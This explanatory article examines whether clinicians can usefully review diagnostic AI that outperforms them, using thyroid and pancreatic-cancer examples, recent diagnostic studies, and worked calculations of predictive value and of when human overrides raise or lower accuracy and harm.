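# Can clinicians oversee diagnostic AI that reads better than they do?

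## What is a clinician expected to do when overseeing a diagnostic AI?

Diagnostic AI is software that infers a patient's condition, or the risk of it, from images, signals, records or conversation. Most of it so far is for radiology, which accounted for about three-quarters of the 1,400 AI-enabled devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared by early 2026, according to Knowable Magazine. Clinicians are usually required to look at the output and decide whether to act on it.

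*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., The BMJ, 2026) describes an ordinary case. An endocrinologist examining a patient's thyroid with ultrasound sees a nodule (a small lump) and judges it to be a benign cyst. An AI tool flags the same nodule as highly suspicious of cancer. If she accepts the flag, the patient may go through unnecessary and possibly harmful care, starting with a biopsy. If she rejects it, she has to document her decision, reassure the patient and justify not doing a biopsy. If the AI was right, she has also delayed cancer treatment and may be liable for the delay. The extra work of disagreeing also pushes her towards the biopsy, whether or not the nodule is cancerous.

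The endocrinologist overrides the AI when she goes against its output. In doing so she draws partly on her interpretive capacity, which is what she can work out unaided from the same data the AI had, here the ultrasound images. She may also know things the AI does not, such as the patient's history, how the neck felt, or how the scan went. *The human variable* (2026), a commentary on a clinical trial of AI in thyroid ultrasound, attributes the wide variation in diagnostic performance partly to differences in operators' experience and scanning technique. So she might have a good reason to distrust the AI's answer, such as a badly angled image, even if she is no better than the AI at reading images.

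A clinician "in the loop", a term that comes from engineering, must review an AI output before it affects care. Nicholson Price, a law professor, gave Michigan Law the example of a skin lesion. There is a human in the loop if software flags a spot on a patient's arm and a dermatologist confirms it, but not if the patient photographs the spot and the software tells them directly that it is precancerous. A diagram from AMIA, the American Medical Informatics Association, adds a looser version, the human "on" the loop, in which the AI acts by itself while a person supervises and steps in if needed. According to AHRQ, the US federal Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, clinicians used to produce the diagnosis, but now they receive one and accept, reject or revise it, which makes them "the final filter".

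All of that is case-level oversight, which means checking the AI's output for one patient. System-level oversight means checking how the AI performs over many patients and deciding where it may be used. In *Clinicians in the Loop of Medical AI*, Price (2025) says that regulators or accreditation laboratories can review a product centrally, but that each hospital has to find out whether it works in its own environment. A large share of the work still falls to individual clinicians, and Price thinks they are poorly prepared for it.

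Checking individual cases and monitoring results across many cases catch different problems. The endocrinologist cannot tell from one nodule that the AI has begun to over-call cysts since its last update, but someone counting several hundred could. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) points out that software updates, new imaging equipment and changes in the local population can all alter an AI's performance. The college, the British professional body for radiologists and cancer specialists, wants a single national monitoring system through which clinicians can report errors. At present every new tool needs its own monitoring, and much of that work falls to the same busy clinicians.

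### What the accuracy figures mean for one patient

How far the endocrinologist should trust the AI's flag depends on how accurate the AI is and how common cancer is among the clinic's patients. Suppose an AI reads 1,000 hypothetical nodules, of which 50 are cancers.

| | AI flags | AI clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Benign | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

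Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients a test flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients it clears, here 855 of 950, also 90%. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged patients who have the disease, here 45 of 140, or 32%. About two-thirds of the nodules this AI flags are therefore false positives, even though it classifies 90% of all nodules correctly.

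Most of the AI's flags in this clinic are false alarms because benign nodules outnumber cancers nineteen to one, not because the software has malfunctioned. Of every 1,000 nodules, it flags 45 of the 50 cancers and 95 of the 950 benign nodules. If the same AI moves to a referral centre where 200 of every 1,000 nodules are cancers, it will flag 180 cancers and 80 benign nodules, and its positive predictive value will rise from 32% to 69% with no change in sensitivity or specificity. In the first clinic, 855 of its 860 all-clears are correct. A clinician who has heard only that the tool is "90% accurate" cannot know that its flags there deserve much less trust than its all-clears.

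Real thyroid practice is probably closer to the first clinic. *The AI "goalkeeper"*, in Clinical Thyroidology for the Public, reports that up to half of people who have any neck imaging have a nodule, and most nodules are benign. So the endocrinologist who thinks "cyst" could well be right in this case even if the AI is more accurate than she is on average.

These figures also depend on knowing which nodules were cancers. Researchers score a diagnosis against a reference standard, the test or outcome they treat as the truth, which for a thyroid nodule is normally the biopsy. If the reference standard is only another doctor's opinion, an AI cannot score higher than that doctor, because every disagreement counts as the AI's mistake. When the endocrinologist overrides the AI and decides against a biopsy, she also gives up the test that would have shown who was right. She may find out years later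 if the nodule grows, or she may never know. Clinics therefore learn much less about the flags they reject than about the ones they accept.

### Three jobs under one name

"Oversight" can mean several kinds of work. In the law review article *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) list nine reasons for putting a person into an automated decision, from correcting mistakes to preserving jobs, and criticize policymakers for rarely saying which they mean. Two of the nine matter most in diagnosis, and they give the clinician three tasks. The corrective role includes catching errors in a single case and fitting a correct finding to the patient, and the accountability role is answering for the decision.

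Most people think first of catching errors. The endocrinologist is trying to catch one when she asks whether the nodule really looks suspicious. Crootof and colleagues give an example from outside medicine. The state of Michigan let a program called MIDAS accuse people of unemployment-benefit fraud with no human involvement, and a later audit found that 93% of those accusations were wrong. Where a human reviewer took part, 44% were wrong. Review seems to have helped, though many false accusations still got through. But almost any attentive reviewer would improve on a program that inaccurate. As the machine improves, there are fewer errors to catch, and the reviewer is less often right when the two disagree.

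Applying a finding to a particular patient is a different skill from making the finding. Crootof and colleagues imagine software that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. That assumption fails for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions, and a physician who knows about the patient's faith can see this without redoing the calculation. Clinicians also need to consider the individual patient when treating thyroid cancer. Many thyroid cancers grow slowly and may never do harm, and a 2026 British consensus statement described by ENT & Audiology News gives priority to finding the minority that need intervention while avoiding overtreatment. Even when the AI correctly identifies a nodule as malignant, whether to operate or watch it still depends on the patient's age, other illnesses and wishes.

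Crootof and colleagues warn that tailoring is easy to overdo, since a reviewer who treats every case as an exception gives up the accuracy the software was supposed to bring. For example, a doctor who simply disbelieves a flag might then find some reason why this patient is special. The doctor would be overriding the diagnosis while presenting the decision as a judgement about the patient.

Answering for the decision means being the person who explains it, hears the complaint and bears the blame. Crootof and colleagues think it is fair to give a human reviewer this responsibility if the reviewer has the power, information, judgement and time to make the final decision. A reviewer without those is a "liability sponge", a term from M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang, whom they cite, for somebody who is held responsible for an outcome they could not affect. In a commentary that Duke Health's *Comment*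 summarises, Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen list similar conditions for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its outputs, authority to challenge them and the practical ability to intervene.

An AI can be better than clinicians at catching errors without being better at the rest of their work. Even a perfect reading of a thyroid scan would not reveal that the patient is a singer who dreads any surgery near the larynx. Price told Michigan Law that explaining results to a patient with kindness and double-checking those results are different tasks, and that whoever puts a clinician in the loop should specify which they expect. Fitting care to the patient may not always remain a human task, because software that reads the whole record and talks with the patient may get good at it. Answering for a diagnosis is less a matter of skill,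 since no medical board can strike a program off its register, however accurate the program is. But doctors have traditionally answered for diagnoses because they could check them, and a clinician overseeing an AI that reads better than she does may have to answer for a diagnosis she cannot check.

### Two ways of exceeding a clinician

How much a clinician can check depends on how the AI outperforms them. It may do the clinician's own task more accurately. Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, gives Knowable Magazine a hypothetical example in which an AI finds 95% of the nodules on chest scans and radiologists find 90%. Because both are looking for the same visible spots, a radiologist who looks again can sometimes see a nodule that the AI found, and Langlotz expects radiologists to catch some of the 5% that it missed. Radiologists in this example can therefore still do some checking,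 even though they read the scans less accurately than the AI.

The AI may also use signals that no clinician can see. For example, software might infer a weak heart muscle from a heart tracing that every cardiologist would call normal. Looking again, asking a more senior cardiologist or getting a second opinion would not help, because they would all see nothing wrong whether the AI was right or not. Their seeing nothing is therefore no evidence against the AI, whereas in Langlotz's example a radiologist's "I see nothing there" is still some evidence, though weaker than it used to be. Any useful check has to come from somewhere else, such as another test or the AI's record on similar patients.

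At the bedside, it can be hard to tell whether the AI weighed a visible feature of the nodule better than the endocrinologist did, picked up a texture too fine for the eye, or is wrong. The flag on the screen looks the same in all three cases, and the neural networks behind such tools typically do not show how they reached an answer. Charles Kahn, who edits the journal *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, described the radiologist's version of the question to Knowable Magazine: "Is that really an abnormality, or am I missing something?"

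### The dispute over clinician review

Official bodies mostly still rely on the clinician. Toro-Tobon and colleagues note that the FDA, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them. *The EU AI Act*, a compliance guide for healthcare facilities, says that human oversight of high-risk systems is also a legal duty in the EU. Owens (2026), in *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, reports that the American Medical Association also insists, in a framework published in August 2026, that doctors remain central to patient care. The Australian and New Zealand radiologists' college, RANZCR (2024), wants professionals involved in decisions "no matter how advanced the AI". Britain's radiologists, medical physicists and radiographers agree in the Royal College of Radiologists' *Expert clinicians must be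 at the forefront of AI healthcare revolution*, but they attach conditions, including funded training and protected time.

Toro-Tobon and colleagues think the model rests on a "fragile assumption" that clinicians already at the limits of their time and attention can care for patients and also reliably catch the errors of complex software. In their view, it shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors. They also object that it asks clinicians both to override opaque algorithms and to interpret the outputs for each patient's clinical, cultural and moral situation, which means doing both in the same few minutes.

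In a Lancet viewpoint, *Who's really in the loop?*, Abulibdeh and colleagues (2026) go further and call the safeguard "symbolic reassurance". They give three connected reasons why it fails. First, AI can amplify existing inequities at a scale no earlier tool reached. Second, some harms fall on people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once, and oversight by one supposedly neutral reviewer does not detect them. Third, clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from seriously questioning an output. The first two problems show up only across many patients, so a single reviewer could not see them however much time she had. Abulibdeh and colleagues propose treating the AI's output as one contribution to a clinical discussion, giving communities the authority to suspend harmful systems, and moving liability from clinicians to the organisations that design and deploy the tools.

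Both articles make arguments rather than report trials, and only experiments and hospital data can settle how often clinicians accept an AI's errors (automation bias). But no experiment is needed to show that review requires an available reviewer. Abulibdeh and colleagues write that clinicians in many poorer countries carry such large patient loads that constant human availability is unrealistic. Price has the same worry about access to specialists, since a tool that can do an ophthalmologist's work loses most of its value if an ophthalmologist has to double-check it.

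*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* (Emanuel, Baker-Butler and colleagues, 2026), a JAMA essay whose authors include the venture capitalist Vinod Khosla, raises a more radical objection. It argues that once an AI is consistently better than physicians, human correction is likely to make its results worse. The doubts raised in the BMJ and Lancet are mostly about whether clinicians have the time and support to review properly. Emanuel and colleagues already count guideline-based treatment and chronic disease management among the tasks at which AI rivals or outperforms physicians, so they would hand over much of the fitting as well.

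## How far does diagnostic AI already exceed clinicians?

Emanuel and colleagues' objection to human correction applies only where AI is consistently better than the physicians correcting it. That depends on the task and on which physicians it is compared with. In several studies from 2026, AI far outperformed physicians at diagnosis, mostly on simulated patients or past records. Trials that used AI with real patients have found smaller benefits.

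### Doing the clinician's own task better

Microsoft's MAI-DxO has one of the widest leads over clinicians. The company's study of the system appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Most medical AI takes in a patient's symptoms, lab results and scans at once and returns a diagnosis, but MAI-DxO works in steps (Reuters, *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor*, 2026). It chooses what to ask the patient, then which tests to order, and revises its working diagnosis as the results arrive.

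*Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study, describes the test. It uses 304 cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published as diagnostic challenges. Each simulated case opens with a few sentences about the patient. One patient is a 29-year-old woman with a sore throat and swelling and bleeding around her tonsils that antibiotics have not helped. The physician or AI can then ask about the patient's history and examination, order a specific test, or commit to a diagnosis.

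A separate language model, the gatekeeper, holds the full case file and reveals only what the player asks for. If the player orders a test that the published case does not mention, the gatekeeper generates a result consistent with the rest of the file. In early trials it answered "not available", which gave away that the player was on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies found eight that might be inappropriate, and agreed that none leaked the diagnosis.

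Another model scores the final answer from one to five. A score of four or more counts as correct and means that treatment based on the answer would be largely the same as treatment based on the true diagnosis. Microsoft's own physicians regraded 112 answers and disagreed with the model's score on five, four of which they thought it had scored too strictly.

MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of the most likely diseases, another picks the tests that best distinguish them, and a third argues against the leading theory. A fourth watches the cost, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. Nori and colleagues give the example of a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal who had drunk hand sanitizer. The underlying model on its own settled on antibiotic toxicity, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong answer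 at a simulated cost of $3,431. The panel considered early on that the patient might have swallowed something toxic on the ward. It asked about hand sanitizer, the patient admitted drinking it, and a blood test confirmed it, at a total simulated cost of $795.

A clinician could check that diagnosis quite easily, because the hard part is thinking of hand sanitizer. Once the AI has suggested it, any doctor can ask the patient about it and order the same test. When an AI outperforms clinicians because it thinks of more possibilities, they may still be able to confirm the ones they would never have thought of.

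Microsoft's MAI-DxO diagnosed 83% of the hard cases correctly, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Physicians scored 22% from memory and 36% with textbooks and online references, less than half the AI's score. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and physicians 47%. MAI-DxO was still wrong in about one in six of the hard cases and one in five of the second set, so a reviewer would have many errors to catch.

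The physicians were working outside their usual role. The 21 who took part in the earlier version had a median of 12 years' experience, but 17 were primary care doctors and four were hospital generalists. The best of them got 41% right. A family doctor would normally refer a patient with a baffling blood disorder to a haematologist, and the published comparison did not include specialist teams either. Nori and colleagues ask whether such a system should compete with one physician or with all the physicians in a hospital.

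For oversight, though, a generalist is often the right comparison. If a clinic uses an AI that covers all of medicine, the doctor seeing the patient will usually review its answers, and that doctor cannot be a specialist in everything the AI might diagnose. The scores suggest that she will often be reviewing a diagnosis she would not have reached herself.

A more serious weakness is that none of the 304 hard cases involves a healthy patient or a harmless complaint, though such patients make up a large share of the people who walk into a clinic. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that they therefore could not measure false positives. An AI that leaned towards rare diseases would lose little on such a test but could send many ordinary patients for needless biopsies. The emergency cases are probably a better guide to daily work, and on those the AI's lead was 33 points, compared with 47 on the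 hard cases.

Most of that lead comes from the underlying general-purpose language model, not from Microsoft's panel of doctors. *Microsoft каже, що їхній штучний інтелект перевершує діагностику лікарів у складних випадках* (Сизов, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 78.9% on the hard cases with only a short prompt. The panel added about four points and cut the simulated cost per case, which was $8,400, by roughly $3,000. It made almost no difference on the emergency cases. A clinician with an ordinary chatbot subscription may therefore already have access to most of this ability, even if her hospital hasn't bought a diagnostic product.

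Microsoft also tried GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. On the hard cases, it scored almost 87% with the panel but only 72% alone, which was worse than the older GPT-5. On the emergency cases, it scored about 85% with or without the panel. A hospital that upgrades to a newer model cannot assume that it will do better on every kind of patient. Newer models may also have memorized some of the test cases. Nori and colleagues had held back 56 cases from 2024 and 2025, most of them too recent for the models they were testing to have read, but a model released in 2026 could have seen those cases in training.

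### Real emergency records

Brodeur and colleagues, at Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, avoided the problem of invented test results by using real patients' records. Their April 2026 study in *Science* includes six experiments with OpenAI's o1-preview and more than a hundred physicians. In one experiment, the model gave a second opinion on 76 emergency patients at three points between triage (the first quick sorting of patients by urgency) and admission to hospital.

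Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors at diagnosing* (2026) describes a patient whose record included lupus, an autoimmune disease that can inflame the heart. The model correctly suggested that lupus might explain what was wrong. A clinician can follow up this suggestion too, because the history of lupus is in the record.

At the early stage, when doctors know least, the model named the correct diagnosis or something very close to it in about 67% of cases. Physicians did so in roughly 50% to 55%, according to the *Science* news item that Human Progress' *AI is starting to beat doctors at making correct diagnoses* reproduces. The lead is smaller than Microsoft's and comes from only 76 patients. Those percentages come to about 51 patients for the model and between 38 and 42 for the physicians. The 95% confidence interval around the model's 67% runs from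 about 56% to 78%.

The model also had only the written record. A doctor at the bedside can see that a patient is grey and sweating, but the model can use that information only if someone writes it down. A comparison based on records alone therefore leaves out some of what clinicians are good at. *Large language model tops physicians on complex diagnostic reasoning tasks* (2026), an epocrates summary for doctors, recommends treating such models as adjuncts until researchers complete prospective studies, which enrol patients first and then follow what happens.

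On the other hand, OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024 and has since released GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, so the 67% probably understates what a current model would score on the same records. We can't estimate the size of the improvement from Microsoft's results, because the patients were different.

### Reading what people cannot see

Language models like these mostly work from facts that a doctor could also read. REDMOD, by contrast, searches abdominal CT scans for early signs of pancreatic cancer that radiologists can miss. A test of it, published in *Gut* in April 2026, included 63 patients who were later diagnosed with the cancer and 430 control patients without it. The 63 patients had been scanned before their diagnosis, and radiologists had originally read their scans as normal.

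REDMOD flagged about 46 of the 63 prediagnostic scans (73%), while radiologists who read the same scans found cancer in about 25 (39%). The software's specificity was about 88%, so it also flagged around 52 of the 430 controls. Half of the cancers were diagnosed clinically more than 475 days (almost 16 months) after the scan.

The radiologists' 39% shows that some of these cancers were visible, at least to readers in a study of pancreatic cancer. REDMOD therefore exceeds clinicians in both ways that matter for checking. Some of its correct flags point to faint signs that a radiologist could find on a second look, and others rest on patterns that no radiologist in the study picked up.

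Those patterns are measurements of texture. A CT scan is a grid of numbers, each recording how strongly a small block of tissue absorbs X-rays, and the computer displays the numbers as shades of grey. Texture features measure how the numbers are arranged within the pancreas, which an average over the whole organ would not show.

For example, suppose a four-by-four patch has eight blocks with a brightness of 40 and eight with a brightness of 60. If every row is 40, 40, 60, 60, the patch has two smooth halves, and only four of its 12 pairs of side-by-side neighbours differ. If the same 16 values form a chessboard, all 12 pairs differ. Both patches have an average brightness of 50, but counting unlike neighbours tells them apart. Common texture features refine this count by recording how often each pair of brightness values occurs, in several directions and at several distances. Some do so after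 a filter has separated fine patterns from coarse ones.

Anyone could see a chessboard, but the differences in a real pancreas may be only a few units, hidden in the scan's random speckle and spread over thousands of blocks. A radiologist typically views the abdomen with a range of about 400 units displayed from black to white, so a difference of three units is less than 1% of the range on her screen. Software can add up thousands of such differences, which the eye cannot do. An early tumour presumably disturbs the gland's structure before it forms a lump, though a texture score alone does not show what has changed in the tissue.

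Because its training does not depend on what radiologists see, software can learn patterns they miss. REDMOD's reference standard is whether the patient later turned out to have cancer, so a scan can count as positive even if every radiologist called it clear. EchoNext, which infers structural heart disease from heart tracings that can look normal to cardiologists, likewise learned from a separate test of the heart.

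But the software may learn from something other than the disease. A different scanner, thicker image slices or a change in the timing of the contrast dye can alter texture. If the cancer patients and the controls were scanned under different conditions, some of the software's accuracy may come from those differences. REDMOD's reliance on texture also makes it vulnerable to distribution shift, a change in patients, equipment or practice that makes an AI less accurate than it was when tested. A radiologist would have trouble noticing either problem because she cannot see the texture.

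### What a REDMOD flag would mean in a clinic

In the test set, 63 of 493 patients (nearly 13%) had cancer. About 46 of REDMOD's 98 flags were correct, a positive predictive value of 47%. The disease is much rarer outside a study. Suppose a hospital ran REDMOD on 10,000 people in a high-risk group, of whom 1% had an early pancreatic cancer.

| | REDMOD flags | REDMOD clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
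| Cancer | 73 | 27 | 100 |
| No cancer | 1,188 | 8,712 | 9,900 |
| Total | 1,261 | 8,739 | 10,000 |

Only 73 of the 1,261 flags, or about 6%, are correct. For every cancer that REDMOD finds, it also flags about 16 people without cancer. If it read scans from a broader population in which one person in 1,000 had the disease, the share of flags that are correct would fall to about 0.6%.

A flag is still useful because it raises a patient's estimated risk from 1% to about 6%, while an all-clear lowers it to about 0.3%. But treating each flag as a diagnosis would be a mistake. The obvious way to pick out the 73 is to ask a radiologist to look again.

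She could confirm only some of them. Radiologists in the study found 39% of the cancers, or 39 of the 100 here. Even if REDMOD had flagged all 39, the other 34 of its 73 correct flags would belong to patients whose scans look normal to her. They would be mixed in with the false alarms, most of which presumably look normal too. If she accepted only the flags she could confirm by eye, she would clear many healthy people but find no more cancers than radiologists did without the software.

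These numbers are also optimistic, because they are right only if REDMOD keeps the accuracy it had on past scans. And finding a cancer 475 days sooner doesn't necessarily give the patient 475 more days of life. If treatment makes no difference, someone who would have died in June still dies in June, but their survival counted from the date of diagnosis is 475 days longer, an effect doctors call lead-time bias.

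There is good reason to hope for more than that with pancreatic cancer, which doctors often find too late to remove surgically. But a surgeon needs to know where the tumour is. If the AI flags a scan in which no one can see a tumour, doctors will probably start with more scans and monitoring, and some of the 475 days may pass before anyone can act.

### Higher scores and healthier patients

In ordinary care, too, a correct diagnosis does not always lead to a better outcome. A randomized trial in Kenyan clinics, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, tested AI support for clinicians during patients' visits. Clinicians with the AI documented better diagnoses and treatment plans, but treatment failure, which means roughly that the patient did not recover as expected, was no less common.

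This could happen for several reasons. Many illnesses seen in primary care clear up regardless of what the doctor writes down. Some patients with the right prescription cannot afford the drug or stop taking it early. The AI may also have led clinicians to write fuller notes, which graders would rate higher, without much changing the care they gave.

Another possibility is that the AI prevented some failures, but too few for a trial to detect. Suppose, using invented numbers, that treatment fails in 40 of every 1,000 patients, 10 of them because of a wrong diagnosis. An AI that corrected 30% of those wrong diagnoses would prevent three failures, lowering the failure rate from 4.0% to 3.7%. A trial would need about 64,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, but a few thousand would be plenty to detect a 30% fall in diagnostic errors if errors were common.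 A trial might therefore find better diagnoses and unchanged outcomes even if the AI does some good.

That is a reason for caution about the result, but the result still counts against the larger claims. If AI support had prevented a large share of treatment failures in those clinics, the trial would have had a much better chance of showing it. The benefit may be greater where misdiagnosis causes more of the harm, such as in an emergency department that sees many heart attacks and strokes.

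Microsoft's simulation probably also exaggerates the effect of better diagnosis because each case ends once the doctor or AI commits to an answer. In practice, a doctor who guesses wrong often finds out within days, when the treatment has not worked or another test comes back. Physicians would therefore have reached the right diagnosis a little later for some of the patients whom only MAI-DxO diagnosed correctly. That delay may do no harm in a slow-growing thyroid cancer, but it can be fatal in sepsis, an extreme reaction to infection.

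Products already in use may also be less impressive than the systems that make the news. In a trial reported in September 2026, certified diagnostic software saved time but did not improve accuracy. Certification is meant to show that a product is safe and performs as its maker intends, and a product can meet that standard without outperforming the clinicians who use it. Saving time can still be valuable where patients wait weeks for a scan result. But a hospital that has bought such software has no grounds to assume that it reads scans better than its staff do, or that clinicians should defer to it when they disagree.

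Researchers have begun to move the more capable systems into hospitals. Сизов reports that in October 2026 Google published a study in *The Lancet* of its conversational system AMIE during real emergency visits, with physicians supervising the conversations live. Microsoft plans to study MAI-DxO at Beth Israel Deaconess, though EconoTimes notes that the company has given no start date. Patients who consent will receive their usual care and talk to MAI-DxO separately, and researchers will compare its recommendations with the doctors'.

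That study should test MAI-DxO on patients who turn out to have nothing serious, unlike the 304 hard cases. It will need a reference standard beyond the doctors' own opinions, such as what the patients prove to have weeks later. Because the patients will receive usual care whatever MAI-DxO recommends, the study can measure how often its advice was correct but not whether following it would have helped the patients.

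## When does a human check improve the result, and when does it make it worse?

A clinician who reviews an AI's diagnoses will correct some of its mistakes, but she will also overrule some of its correct diagnoses. Her review raises accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. This becomes harder as the AI improves, because it makes fewer mistakes for her to catch and she has more chances to overrule a correct diagnosis. A clinician who improved the results of last year's software may therefore worsen those of a more accurate version, even if her own skill has not changed.

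### The break-even condition

Consider a diagnosis with only two possible answers, such as cancer or no cancer, so that overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one. Let a be the AI's accuracy, meaning the share of all cases it gets right. Let h be the share of its errors that the clinician corrects, and f the share of its correct answers that she wrongly overrides. After her review, the correct diagnoses are the AI's right answers that she left alone, a(1 − f), plus the wrong answers that she corrected, (1 − a)h:

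final accuracy = a(1 − f) + (1 − a)h

The review helps if this total is greater than a. Subtracting a from both sides leaves (1 − a)h > af, and dividing by f and by (1 − a) gives the break-even condition:

h/f > a/(1 − a)

An AI with 80% accuracy gives four right answers for each wrong one, so a clinician's check improves the result only if she is more than four times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one. At 90% accuracy she has to be more than nine times as likely, and at 98% more than 49 times.

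Suppose an AI reads 1,000 cases and gets 950 right. A clinician reviews its answers, correcting 40% of the wrong ones and overriding 5% of the right ones. She fixes 20 diagnoses but introduces about 48 errors, so accuracy falls from 95% to about 92%. She is eight times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, but the AI gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so she would need to be 19 times as likely just to break even. If the AI were only 80% accurate, the same rates would fix 80 diagnoses and introduce 40 errors, raising accuracy to 84%. At these rates, her review lowers accuracy once the AI is more than about 89% accurate.

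Her doubt works like a diagnostic test for AI errors, and it has the same weakness as the thyroid flags because those errors are rare. Only 20 of her roughly 68 overrides are right. She may never find this out without the biopsies she decided against.

A more accurate AI cannot fully make up for a clinician who often overrides its right answers. If the clinician overrides a fraction f of them, final accuracy with a perfect AI is 1 − f, or 95% when f is 5%. *Theoretical Exploration of Error Thresholds for Clinical AI Decision Support in Nursing*, a simulation study, also predicts a minimum error rate. It assumes that experienced clinicians doing simple tasks defer least to the AI. In the simulation, if those clinicians' own accuracy is 70% or less, even a perfect AI cannot bring the team's error rate below 10%.

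A clinician who sees nothing relevant in the data is in an even worse position. If a heart tracing looks normal to her whether or not the heart is weak, she cannot tell the AI's errors from its correct answers. She will override both at the same rate, so h/f is 1, and her overrides will do more harm than good if the AI is right more than half the time.

If a clinician can read the image and always goes with her own answer, the final accuracy is the same as hers alone. To improve on an AI that reads better than she does, she has to override it selectively. If her mistakes are unrelated to the AI's, she should override it only when her confidence in her own reading is higher than the AI's accuracy on similar cases. If the AI is right 95% of the time on those cases, she needs to be more than 95% sure, and her confidence has to match how often she is actually right.

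The condition is stricter for an open-ended diagnosis. A doctor who correctly rejects "antibiotic toxicity" doesn't improve measured accuracy unless she also identifies hand sanitizer as the cause, so h counts only the cases in which she also finds the right answer.

### When a less accurate result is better for patients

The calculation so far counts every mistake equally, but missing a cancer is usually worse than doing an unnecessary biopsy. If each error the clinician corrects would have done w times as much harm as each error she introduces, the ratio she needs is a/(1 − a) divided by w. If the AI is 95% accurate and w is 5, the required ratio falls from 19 to 3.8, and the clinician who corrected 20 diagnoses but spoiled 48 reduces harm overall.

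The direction of the overrides therefore matters. In the thyroid clinic described earlier, the AI read 1,000 nodules, missed 5 of the 50 cancers and raised 95 false alarms. Suppose one missed cancer does as much harm as 20 needless biopsies (an invented figure), and two reviewers each check the AI's readings. The cautious reviewer accepts every flag and also orders biopsies for 22 patients the AI cleared, two of whom have cancer. The sceptical reviewer accepts every all-clear but dismisses 43 flags, three of which correctly identified cancer.

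| | Missed cancers | Needless biopsies | Accuracy | Harm, in biopsies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 5 | 95 | 90.0% | 195 |
| With the cautious reviewer | 3 | 115 | 88.2% | 175 |
| With the sceptical reviewer | 8 | 55 | 93.7% | 215 |

The cautious reviewer lowers accuracy but reduces harm, while the sceptical one raises accuracy but increases harm. The effects on harm depend on counting a missed cancer as equal to 20 biopsies. The cautious reviewer is worth having if a missed cancer counts for more than 10 biopsies, and the sceptical one if it counts for less than about 13. For slow-growing thyroid cancers, the right weight could well be low enough to favour the sceptical reviewer. It is presumably much higher for pancreatic cancer, where accuracy is an especially poor guide. In the example of REDMOD reading scans from 10,000 people, a radiologist who rejected all its flags would raise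 accuracy from 88% to 99% but find no cancers.

The a in the break-even condition should be the AI's accuracy on the kind of output the reviewer is checking. Most of the thyroid flags are false alarms, so even a reviewer with mediocre judgement can improve accuracy by dismissing flags. The all-clears are right 171 times for each time they are wrong, so almost nobody could improve accuracy by overriding them.

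In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also warn that overseers can introduce their own errors and biases.

### Why h depends on whose errors overlap

A clinician can correct an AI's error only if she doesn't make the same one. Suppose she reads 85% of 1,000 cases correctly on her own and the AI reads 95% correctly, so she makes 150 errors and it makes 50. If all 50 of the AI's errors are among her 150, she will misread every case that needs correcting. If the errors are unrelated, she will read about 42 of the 50 correctly. If they never overlap, she will read all 50 correctly. The two accuracy figures are the same in all three scenarios, so a hospital can't tell from them whether she would be useful as a reviewer.

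These are upper limits, because a clinician may read the case correctly and still defer to the AI. Experiments on override behaviour can measure how often that happens.

Some causes of error are likely to affect both clinicians and AI. Blurred scans and rare diseases with few recorded cases are hard for both, and an AI that learned from clinicians' labels may also have learned their mistakes. Other errors are specific to AI. For example, an AI could mistake a surgical clip for a lesion, but a radiologist would recognize the clip at once. When developers remove errors that look silly to clinicians, they improve the AI but also remove the errors clinicians were best at catching.

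### Telling doubt about a wrong answer from doubt about a right one

*Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) describes overseers using signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people pick out a faint signal from noise. Each AI output raises some degree of doubt in the reviewer. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but some correct outputs look more suspicious than some wrong ones.

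Her decision then depends on two separate things, her sensitivity and her response bias. Sensitivity here is how far apart the two ranges lie, and it measures how well she can tell right outputs from wrong ones, unlike the sensitivity of a medical test. Response bias is how much doubt she needs before she overrides. Telling a clinician to be more vigilant, or to trust the AI more, may change only her response bias, in which case h and f rise or fall together.

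To see how much this helps, suppose the doubts of the clinician with h at 40% and f at 5% follow two bell curves of the same width, one for the AI's right answers and one for its wrong answers. She becomes more reluctant to override, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The AI again reads 1,000 cases with 95% accuracy.

| Right answers she overrides | Errors she corrects | Diagnoses rescued | Diagnoses spoiled | Net change |
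|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40% | 20 | 48 | −28 |
| 1% | 17% | 9 | 10 | −1 |
| 0.25% | 8% | 4 | 2 | +2 |

The last row shows about the best the clinician can do. With ideal restraint, she adds one or two correct diagnoses per 1,000 cases, but to do so she has to accept the AI's output almost every time. A hospital that saw this pattern might reasonably ask whether she was reviewing the cases.

To do much better, she needs evidence that moves the curves further apart. If the patient's history or a second test doubled the distance between them, she could correct 68% of the AI's errors while overriding only 1% of its right answers, a net gain of about 24 correct diagnoses per 1,000. Looking harder at the same image probably would not have that effect, especially if the AI already extracts more from it than she can.

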